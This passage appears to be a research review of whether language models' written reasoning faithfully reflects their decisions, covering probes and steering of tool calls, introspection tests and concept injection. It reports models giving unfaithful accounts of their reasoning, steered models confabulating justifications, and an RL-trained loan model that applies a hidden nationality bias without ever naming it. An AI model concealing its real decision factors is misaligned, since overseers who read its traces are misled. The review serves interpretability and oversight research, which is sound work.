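METR's criterion is more lenient than Anthropic's, since a trace passes if it shows the main steps, even if the model is untruthful about where they came from. In METR's example, a model writes that it saw a multiplication in a dream and then works it out. When METR required the model to admit in its trace that it was using a clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, and this may have made them mention the clues more often.

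Both sides regard the trace as working memory, but they disagree about how much a reader can learn from it. METR's results show that when a model needs to write out its steps, the steps have so far been readable and detailed enough to reveal what it is doing. The scrambled traces in iGSM show that this isn't guaranteed, because a model can learn to use text that no checker would accept as reasoning. A readable trace from a hard problem is therefore good evidence of what the model calculated, but much weaker evidence of why it chose that calculation or whether something else suggested the answer.

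Outsiders can't easily repeat these tests on the strongest models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that some well-known failures of reasoning models no longer occur in models from GPT-5.5 onwards. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces needed to check this.

### When a tool returns new information

All of these experiments used models that wrote a trace without calling tools. A tool can return information that is in neither the prompt nor the network. If the answer depends on that information, the model can't settle on the right answer before the call, except by a lucky guess. For example, no probe could read today's exchange rate from the activations of a model that hasn't looked it up. If a probe can first read the answer when the rate arrives, before the model writes anything more, then the tool's result settled the answer and the text after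 it is at most an explanation.

But many calls return something the model could have produced itself. ReTool's model often called Python on simple problems it could solve alone. On such problems, the answer might be readable before the call, and the program would only confirm it. A model that remembers the answer 233,168 can still write a loop, receive that number and say the program found it.

To find out which happened, researchers could change what the tool returns. Suppose the program prints 233168, but the harness gives the model 233186 instead. There are three likely outcomes:

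- The model answers 233,186. The returned number determined the answer.
- It answers 233,168 without comment. The answer came from somewhere else, and a trace that credits the program is unfaithful.
- It writes that the number looks wrong and runs the program again. The model used the result, even if its answer doesn't change in the end.

The last two outcomes could end in the same answer, so the researchers would have to read the rollout as well as score it.

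Cutting a trace also needs more care when the model has tools. If researchers delete everything after a certain point, they would have to restore the environment to its state at that point. They would also remove the tool results along with the reasoning, so a changed answer could come from either loss. To test the reasoning alone, they would have to keep the calls and results and delete only the model's comments between them. If the answer stayed the same, the results were enough to produce it without the comments.

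Making the model answer before and after each tool call would show which results moved it towards its final answer. It wouldn't show why the model made those calls, because choosing a call is a separate decision, which the model may make before discussing it in the written reasoning.

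## Does the written reasoning decide the action, or follow it?

In several open models, researchers can often predict whether the model will call a tool, and which one, from its activations before it has written any reasoning. This suggests that the model decides first and finds reasons afterwards. But the reasoning could still have changed the choice even when the early prediction is accurate, and some evidence from 2026 suggests that reasoning does change it.

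### Predicting the call before the trace begins

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each task in their main benchmark, When2Call, gives the model a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The model should call a tool in about 57% of the tasks, and in the rest it should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. They built a second benchmark from BFCL, mixing simple tool tasks with requests that don't fit any available tool.

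The researchers recorded whether each model called a tool, then trained probes to predict this from the activations. If x is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, the probe's estimated probability of a call is

ŷ = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w contains the probe's weights, and σ turns the weighted sum w · x into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained separate probes for nine positions, from just before the trace to just after it, at about every fourth layer.

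The probes were evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random rollout with a tool call than to one without. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Before the first word of reasoning, the probe on the best layer had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUROC dipped early, about 5% of the way through the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end.

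Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. A simpler possibility is that activations in the middle of a sentence mostly help to predict the next word, while the information about the call remains at earlier positions, where the network can still use it.

The early prediction agreed with the prediction at the end of the trace in over 80% of cases, and the late prediction almost always matched what the model did. Always predicting a call would be right about 57% of the time on When2Call if the models acted as they should, so the early probe does much better than a simple guess. Nearly a fifth of its predictions may still differ from the late ones, perhaps because the probe was wrong or because the model changed course while reasoning. Making the model act immediately, without a trace, would help to distinguish these explanations. In a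 third model, GPT-OSS-20B, the early and late predictions agreed less often.

Probes can also find answers to questions before the trace begins, which *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats as established.

### A decision or a feature of the prompt?

The early probe may be detecting simple features of the prompt. If the list of tools is empty, for example, a few lines of code could predict that the model won't call one. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report how well a classifier does with the prompt text alone, so we can't tell how much of the early score comes from such features.

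Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, made this comparison for the choice between tools. They averaged a model's activations at the end of the prompt over two or three example requests for each tool, then matched each new request to the tool with the most similar average. This often identified the right tool, but so did a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers and was given only the request. When the candidate tools were similar, the encoder did better than the activations of two of the three models tested. A probe that picks the weather tool may therefore only be detecting that the request is about the weather.

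But activations also contain information that is hard to get from the wording alone. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it asks for a change in an outside system. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of test requests.

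They then tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is in the request. The probes were 20 to 24 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier based on words or a sentence encoder. However, they were detecting what the request required, which may differ from what the model would do.

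A probe that detects something about the coming action may be detecting an inclination that the reasoning could still reverse, as happened with the Python question in the last section.

### Pushing a model towards a call

To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues turned it into a steering vector. They averaged the activations just before the trace over rollouts that ended in a tool call (μ₊) and over rollouts that didn't (μ₋). The vector is the difference,

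v = μ₊ − μ₋,

and steering changes an activation h to

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative α pushes it away. The researchers used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, which needed 10, 20 and 30 because its activations were larger. The table gives the percentage of choices that flipped with written reasoning switched on, out of 100 choices for each combination of model, benchmark and direction.

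| Model and benchmark | Direction | Weakest steering | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Towards a call | 16 | 38 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Away from a call | 10 | 26 | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Towards a call | 11 | 32 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Away from a call | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Towards a call | 3 | 13 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Away from a call | 10 | 9 | 11 |
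| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Towards a call | 29 | 52 | 79 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Away from a call | 9 | 27 | 58 |

According to the paper's abstract, steering flipped 7% to 79% of choices, but weak steering flipped as few as 3%, or 2% with Qwen's reasoning switched off. As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. It flipped no choices, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the network.

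However, the steering was very strong. Setting α = 1 would be enough to move the average no-call activation to the average call activation. The weakest setting moved activations four times as far, yet flipped only 3% to 16% of choices. If the early state worked like a switch, we would expect more flips at that strength. The strongest settings may put the network into states it never reaches in normal use.

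The researchers took the vector from the activations before the trace, but they added it while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote the trace and the answer. The steering could therefore have changed the decision during the reasoning or just before the call. The experiment shows that this direction affects tool calls, but it does not show that the model has already chosen before the trace begins. Steering only at the last position of the prompt would test that more directly.

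Wu and colleagues did steer only at that position, to switch the model from one tool to another. At a steering strength of 0.7, they got the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs across eight models. But their prompts already contained the beginning of a tool call, so the model wrote the tool's name next, with no chance to reason first. The steering acted on the network's last layer, where it could change only the first token of the name, so it could not switch get_weather to get_news, which start with the same token.

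Wu and colleagues also checked whether steering did more than make the new tool's name more likely. They compared the steering vector with one designed only to raise the name's score. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the steering vector switched more tool calls, which suggests that part of the choice forms before the last layer.

A single direction in activation space may still be too simple to describe a tool decision. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* reports that steering could increase or suppress tool use in five open models. But the activations at steps with tool calls didn't consistently align with the steering vector, and activation patterns were largely different for different tools.

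### The reasons a steered model gives

In one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only tool available is set_volume. Normally, the model writes that the tool can't play music and declines. When steered towards a call, it again writes in its trace that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then concludes that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and makes that call.

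Steering a model away from calling a tool can stop it from making a suitable call. When a user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model calls a suitable search tool. The steered model writes almost three times as much, suggests that the tool might need the state as well as the city, and asks the user for more information.

To see how common these patterns were, the researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each steered response with the normal one and put it into one of six categories. The two judges agreed on about three quarters of roughly 800 pairs. The table gives percentages for the pairs they agreed on, at the strongest steering, with both models and benchmarks combined.

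| Change in the steered response | Flipped to a call (161) | Flipped to no call (88) | Did not flip (353) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated support: invents facts, default values or what the user wants | 67 | 5 | 1 |
| Constraint override: admits an obstacle, then dismisses it | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflated deliberation: hedges and reconsiders much more | 0 | 33 | 29 |
| Decision instability: wavers between actions | 2 | 36 | 1 |
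| Seamless divergence: argues fluently for the other action | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| No meaningful difference | 0 | 0 | 68 |

The claim that models rationalise a choice imposed by steering fits the cases where steering produced a tool call much better than those where it prevented one. When steering produced a call, the model almost always justified it in its reasoning trace by making something up or dismissing an obstacle, whereas in most traces where the call was prevented, it hedged or wavered.

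Even in the first group, the categories don't show whether the decision or the reasoning came first. If no tool fits the request, the model can only argue for calling one by inventing something or ignoring the mismatch. The steering may have fixed the choice, which the model then justified, or it may have distorted the reasoning, which then led to the call.

Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by giving the steered trace to the unsteered model. If the model then calls set_volume, the written argument is enough to produce the call. If it doesn't, the steering probably worked mainly outside the text. Zaman and Srivastava's test of hints, described in the last section, used the same idea.

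Other results from the steering experiment suggest that the trace has some influence. Steering flipped Qwen's choices more often with reasoning switched on. At the strongest setting on When2Call, 62% flipped to a call with reasoning and 29% without. If the trace had no effect on the choice, it shouldn't make the choice easier to change. But a longer output also gives the steering more tokens to act on, so the content of the trace may not be responsible.

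The choices that steering flipped also had longer traces before steering than those that did not change, in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction. For Qwen on When2Call, the unsteered traces averaged 420 tokens for choices that flipped to a tool call and 158 for those that did not. If longer traces are a sign of harder choices, steering mostly changed close decisions.

### When the activations show a need that the model doesn't act on

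A model may also call a tool it doesn't need, or fail to call one it does. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tasks ranging from simple sums and well-known facts to trillion-scale arithmetic and invented facts that no model could have memorised. A tool counted as necessary if the model failed the task without it. In six models, probes on the activations before the response predicted whether a tool was necessary with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

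Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool worked less well. It removed some unnecessary calls, but also some necessary ones. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't produce a valid call.

Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose whether each response opened with an instruction to answer directly or to use a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average. On Qwen3-4B, they also tried choosing the instruction by asking the model whether it could manage without a tool. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the model's own answer, so the activations were a slightly better guide in this case.

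In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition of need, under which a model needed a tool for a question if it gave at least one wrong answer in ten attempts without the tool. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made the wrong choice about whether to call a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

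The researchers also asked the models to say, yes or no, whether a tool was necessary. They scored the answers by a correlation that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The answers scored only 0.07 to 0.23 on arithmetic, while probes scored above 0.4 at many layers and positions in most of the models. One model said that a tool was unnecessary for every factual question. Asking the models also changed up to 49% of their subsequent choices about tools.

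Cheng, Fan and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. In most of the wrong choices they traced, the first probe was right about the need, but the model acted against it. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the end of the prompt, which drive the next token. The same was true in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They conclude that information about need fails to turn into action. The geometry is only weak support for this, because even unrelated vectors are usually almost at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions.

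Steering along the second probe's direction reversed 66% to 100% of the wrong choices, so this direction affects the call. The first probe has no equivalent test, because the output doesn't directly show whether the model has recognised a need.

These results also may not show that a model represents its need for a tool. The researchers train the probe on hundreds of examples labelled with the model's past successes and failures, so the probe could learn that the model fails at long multiplication even if the network never represents that failure. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out that the probe relies on such clues to difficulty. When they used their probe on ordinary question-answering datasets without retraining it, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. Cheng, Fan and colleagues found the need for a tool harder to predict for factual questions than for arithmetic,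 where difficulty is visible in the expression.

Choo and colleagues also found that models classified requests in words much less accurately than probes did from the models' activations. Part of the difference may be because the probes learned the categories from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw only four examples in the prompt.

### Stating the right strategy and doing something else

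In the previous experiments, the better judgement was in the model's activations. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which the model wrote down the better judgement but often did not act on it.

The game is a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons that give random rewards. A player who presses only the best button so far may miss a better one. A standard strategy, called upper confidence bound, handles this by adding a bonus to each button's average reward, with larger bonuses for buttons the player has tried less often. The player then presses the button with the highest total.

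The researchers told Gemma2 27B to write out this strategy, calculate the values and act on them. According to the paper, the model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations, although the percentages in the paper's breakdown add up to about 90%. In 58.1% of all steps, the model calculated correctly but then pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. It both calculated correctly and pressed the right button in only 21.6% of steps.

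In those 58.1% of steps, the calculation recommended a different action from the one the model took, so it neither determined the action nor justified it afterward. The model could write out the strategy because the prompt asked for it, while its choice followed a habit of sticking with familiar buttons.

Reinforcement learning weakened this habit. Schmied and colleagues trained smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on reasoning the models wrote themselves, rewarding them for the results of their actions. After training, both models earned rewards closer to those of the best possible play. The 2B model explored less early in training, but by the end it tried 12% more of the available buttons. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%.

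They also trained the 2B model on tic-tac-toe. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. Against a strong search program, the model went from losing almost every game to drawing on average.

The researchers say that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. The models' better play after training is consistent with this, but the researchers measured the gap directly only in the untrained 27B model. To confirm the claim, they would have to compare the same model's written calculations with its actions, both before and after training.

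In the bandit game, the benefit of training depended on written reasoning. The 2B model trained without it barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. This is evidence that writing can help a model choose better actions, even though some models' actions don't follow what they write.

### When the decision forms during the trace

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a case where the model's decision seems to form while it is reasoning. The model had to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was right in only about 13% of cases, for example when someone had made a factual mistake.

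With its written reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, this fell to 23.2%, but the share of useful opportunities it missed rose from 2.6% to 57.9%. Switching on reasoning therefore changed a large share of the model's actions.

Probes gave similar results. They could first read the decision during the trace when reasoning was switched on, but already at the end of the prompt in a version that the researchers had trained to decide without reasoning.

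This differs from what Esakkiraja and colleagues found in a smaller model from the same family, perhaps because the tasks differ. Whether a list of tools contains one for playing music may be obvious from the prompt, but deciding whether a conversation needs an interruption may take several steps. That would fit the pattern that models settle on answers early mainly when the questions are easier.

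Mendi and Bent also point out ways tests like these can mislead. A probe that always predicts silence would be right about 87% of the time on their task, so they needed a measure that accounts for the imbalance. Near the end of a trace, a probe may just pick up a decision the text has already stated, which could explain much of the near-perfect late score in the tool experiments. Removing the trace also changes how the model operates, so a changed action doesn't prove that the arguments in the trace mattered. A fairer comparison would keep reasoning on and replace only the content of the trace.

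## Can a model explain afterwards how it reached a result?

When explaining a result afterwards, a model can usually repeat what the transcript contains, and some models can also state which factors influence their choices. There is much less evidence that models can describe a calculation inside the network. To test such explanations, researchers need to know something about the real process, so they trace it, train it into the model or plant part of it.

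### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It reports that two paths through the network work on the sum in parallel. One estimates the total, and the other works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate is from 90 to 99, for example, the total must be 95, because 6 + 9 ends in 5.

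When the researchers asked the model how it had found 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1: 6 and 9 make 15, so you write down 5, carry 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9. This method gives the right answer, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal that the model's account is false. The model did work out that 6 + 9 ends in 5, as it described, but its account replaces the estimate it used with a carry.

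Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but those texts don't describe how a neural network adds, so it had to develop its own method. The researchers didn't test this idea. If it is right, the model's answer reflects how people describe addition.

The evidence for the two paths comes from a method called circuit tracing. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe how it works:

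1. The researchers train a replacement for parts of the network. It imitates the original using 30 million features, many of which stand for something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a rhyme.
2. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of which features contributed to which other features and to the answer.
3. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

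For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then contribute to the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it was using the state as an intermediate step.

The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the computation. So something like carrying could happen in a part of the network the researchers couldn't see. Even if it did, the model's account would be incomplete, because it doesn't mention the estimate.

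Circuit tracing can also support a model's account. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, the step it described. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of that calculation in its features. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted number to choose steps that led to it.

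### What people get wrong about their own choices

Psychologists have found similar errors in people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

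In experiments on choice blindness, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but sometimes used a card trick to hand over the other one. Most people didn't notice the swap. They explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some mentioned details that only this face had, such as earrings.

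Nisbett and Wilson argued that people can report the contents of their minds, such as what they are looking at, feeling or planning, much better than they can report causes. A shopper who thought the last pair of stockings felt softest could truthfully report that impression, but would be wrong to think the stockings had caused it, because the order of comparison had. A trace can mislead in the same way when a hint affects the answer by influencing the model's arguments but does not appear in the trace.

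Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, cite evidence that people may judge whether they have memorised something by how familiar it seems, without checking the memory itself. Anthropic found something similar in Claude. By default, a circuit makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information, and features for familiar names switch this circuit off. Sometimes the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, and then it makes something up. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features themselves, Claude claimed quite consistently that Michael Batkin, a name it didn't know, played chess.

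Models' mistaken explanations of their own reasoning resemble people's, but may have different causes. Models learn from text by people who misjudge their own motives, so a model could imitate such explanations even if its network worked nothing like a brain.

### Skills that models learned but couldn't describe

If researchers teach a model a skill with a known rule, they can ask for the rule afterwards and mark the answer. In one such experiment, they trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do four tasks without writing any reasoning:

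- **Sorting:** put four to eight numbers in increasing order.
- **Table lookup:** find the numbers for two Greek letters in one table, subtract the smaller from the larger, and find the colour for the result in another table. If α is 9 and β is 4, the answer is the colour listed for 5.
- **Hot Square Capture:** play a new game on a four-by-four board, in which a piece can capture only from "hot" squares, arranged like the squares of one colour on a chessboard.
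- **Chess:** give the first move of the solution to a puzzle.

The instructions for the table task never mentioned subtraction, and both tables changed with every example. The model therefore had to learn to subtract and do it each time, so the researchers knew which step to look for in its explanation.

The models got better at all four tasks, but their explanations of chess and Hot Square Capture did not improve along with their play. They typically made up rules for Hot Square Capture, which was new to them. They could usually explain the sorting, although they sometimes described the order as alphabetical. Their correct explanations of sorting are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because they had access to the sorted list and increasing order is the obvious guess.

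In an earlier version of the table task, the model had to add the two numbers, and it often stated this rule correctly after training. The researchers then found that it had stated the rule about as often before training. Without that comparison, they would have mistaken lucky guesses for self-knowledge.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train both models on Hot Square Capture, with written reasoning before each move. Both learned the game, but neither could state its rules. Llama produced incorrect rules, while gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it didn't know the rules. This looks like intuition, although the model had room to write out its steps.

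These failures may have other causes. The training was so narrow that the models did notably worse on slightly different tasks, such as inserting a new number into a sorted list. They may not have learned a general rule that they could state. The long chess training also damaged the models' ability to discuss chess, and they often answered questions about it with a move, so their poor explanations may reflect that damage. Both models were also fairly small, which may have contributed.

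### A factor that the model never mentions

An explanation may also leave out the factor that decided the result. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a preliminary experiment in which researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a model a crude bias. The experiment examined reasoning the model wrote before its decision, so it doesn't test retrospective reports directly. But it shows what evidence someone would have if they later read the transcript to find out why the model made its decision.

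The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to approve or reject loan applications. Each application listed the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The researchers marked "approve" as correct for every Canadian and "reject" for every American, and trained the model with GRPO. Most of the reward depended on the recommendation, and smaller parts depended on giving a valid answer and using the right format.

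After about 150 training steps, the model had learned the bias. On 2,000 new applications, its decisions followed nationality about 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. It used the words "Canadian" or "American" in 43.9% of its responses, mostly when summarising the application, compared with 42.8% before training.

The researchers compared the model's responses to two applications that were identical except for nationality. Both applicants were 65-year-old men whose expenses exceeded their income by $1,090. The model treated this as a minor concern for the Canadian and as a sign of high risk for the American. Each argument seems reasonable alone, so a reader can see the bias only by comparing them.

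To test whether these arguments affected the decision, the researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the application, kept the original reasoning and had the model make a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The recommendations therefore depended mostly on the reasoning, which nationality had already influenced.

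The omission may partly reflect the model's earlier training, since chat models learn to avoid judging people by nationality. However, the model also rarely stated its criterion when the researchers used more acceptable ones, such as age or occupation, except when the criterion was whether income exceeded expenses. These results are less certain because another language model judged whether a response used the criterion or merely mentioned it.

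As in the hint experiments, the outcome reward gave the model no reason to name the true factor. If someone had asked the model afterwards why it rejected the American, it could have repeated the argument about risk from its own text. The experiment didn't include that question, so we don't know whether the model would have reported the bias.

### Accurate reports from training on decisions alone

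The most encouraging result so far comes from an experiment in which the model had no earlier reasoning to reread. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had five hidden preferences, with weights that the researchers drew at random and scaled to lie between −100 and 100. The value of an option x to a character is

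U(x) = Σ_i p_i · (x_i − min_i) / (max_i − min_i),

where p_i is the weight of attribute i, x_i is its value, and min_i and max_i are the ends of its range. Suppose a character gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of +40, and ignore the other three attributes. One machine is 20% of the way up the noise range and 30% of the way up the price range, so it scores −20 + 12 = −8. Another, at 50% and 90%, scores −50 + 36 = −14, and the character prefers the first. Common sense wouldn't lead a model to guess that someone likes paying more, so it has to learn such preferences from the choices.

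The training examples contained only choices between two options, answered A or B, and never mentioned the attribute weights. The training was supervised, not reinforcement learning, and updated only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the fixed model. Afterwards, in a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They use "faithfulness" to mean the correlation between the weights it reported and the weights they inferred from its choices.

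| Stage of training, 32B model | Choices match the hidden weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model had nearly mastered the choices but could not yet describe them. By the later one, its reports had become accurate without any training on reports. Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports did not become accurate. The reports of the 4B and 8B models even tended to be the opposite of what their choices showed, which the researchers can't explain. Among Gemma models, a 31B model reported accurately but a much smaller one did not.

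Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a change inside the network by removing the adapter's layers one after another. The later checkpoint reacted five or six layers earlier than the other, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers. Perhaps the parts of the network that put information into words can use it only if it arrives early enough. To test this, the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 14B model's 40 layers. This made its reports much more faithful than training later layers as well.

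They also checked whether choosing and reporting used the same parts of the adapter. For 32 new characters, they trained one adapter on top of each checkpoint and estimated how much each part contributed to the choices and to the reports. They compared the two patterns with a measure that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. We would expect this overlap in the faithful models if their reports depended on the same preferences that drove their choices.

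The scores overlapped too much to show whether an individual model was faithful. Every faithful model in this comparison was built on the later checkpoint, so the measure may partly reflect other differences between the checkpoints. A faithful model with a low score could be what the researchers call a correct confabulator, which reports accurately but through a process unconnected to its decisions.

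In the experiment, the model reported its weights in a conversation where it hadn't made a choice, so it was describing a lasting preference, much as a person might know that they dislike noise. A model could report such preferences correctly and still be unable to say how it reached a particular decision.

### Planting a concept in the network

Researchers can test a model's reports about its state at a particular moment by creating that state themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with concept injection, a form of steering, to find out whether changing a model's activations can change its report.

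Lindsey sets out four criteria for what the paper calls introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What the report must do | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Describe the internal state correctly | Claude describes carrying the 1 |
| Grounding | Change if the state changes | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because training taught it to |
| Internality | Draw on the state inside the network, without relying on the model's own earlier text | A steered model sees that it keeps mentioning one subject and infers that something is wrong |
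| Metacognitive representation | Come from an internal registration of the state, before the model puts it into words | A model begins "I am thinking about", and the injected concept makes "love" the likeliest next word |

The last criterion is the hardest to test. If researchers ask a model what it is thinking about, the injected concept can supply the answer directly. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Injecting "love" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes", so the model seems to need an extra step. Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence and that the experiments don't demonstrate the representation this criterion requires.

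Lindsey made a concept vector for each of 50 random words by recording the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, then added the vector while the model processed the question and answered. To pass, the model had to write coherently and report noticing the injection before naming the concept.

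Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the layer and strength that worked best. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one. None of the base models, which were trained only to predict text, passed more often than they gave false alarms. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse.

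Several controls make simple explanations less likely:

- Injecting the same concepts before unrelated questions to which the answer was no didn't produce more yes answers.
- The model might have claimed to detect a thought only to have a chance to mention the concept. But when the prompt let it talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.
- Random vectors had an effect only at a much greater strength, and then in 9 of 100 trials.

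Success depended strongly on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 injections led to answers that suggested awareness of the concept. An injected concept could also affect the text without leading to a correct report. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and then added that the ocean remained calm.

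Even successful answers contained details that nobody could check, such as one model's description of an injected thought as standing out unnaturally. Lindsey regards only the detection and the name of the concept as confirmed, and warns that the rest may be made up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a retrospective report. The researchers inserted an unsuitable word, "bread", into the model's previous answer as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, Opus 4.1 called it an accident. But when they also injected the concept of bread into the activations from just before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. So the model seems to have used activations from before the word appeared to judge whether it had meant to write it.

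Unlike people in the choice-blindness experiments, who accepted a choice they hadn't made, the model rejected a word it hadn't written. It stopped rejecting the word when the researchers also changed its earlier internal state. The model was therefore using some information about its past state that an outside reader of the transcript wouldn't have. That information indicated whether the word fitted what the model had been about to write, but didn't explain why the model wrote what it did.

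### Does the model notice an injection or only something odd?

Singh and colleagues argue that such tests don't establish introspection in the strong sense, because a model may pass by noticing that something is unusual. In Lindsey's test, the model's state is unusual in exactly the trials where a researcher has changed its activations. A correct "yes" therefore can't show whether the model detected the change itself or only that its state was unusual.

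To test whether a model can detect changes to its activations specifically, the researchers added trials that changed the prompt and left the activations alone. In what they call the gaslight condition, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. A model with this specific ability should not report an injection here.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's main result, with few false alarms in normal trials and a fair number of correct detections. But they also reported injections in the gaslight trials. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Llama was close to chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Outsiders can't alter the activations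 of the Claude models that Lindsey tested, so we don't know whether those would have done better.

Singh and colleagues also set a stricter standard, called second-order computation, which requires the network to represent something about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess". Suppose a simple rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are larger than usual. It would detect many injections and its reports would depend on the activations, but nobody would call it self-knowledge. We can't tell from a model's accuracy alone whether it is using such a rule or genuinely monitoring its own states.

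They found a more basic problem in experiments where models predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' activations. In one experiment, the label depended on how strongly a remembered fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, competed with a false statement in the prompt, such as that Rome is. Llama-3-70B predicted one set of these three-way labels correctly 46% of the time. A simple classifier that received only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50%, so the model didn't need access to its own activations to reach 46%.

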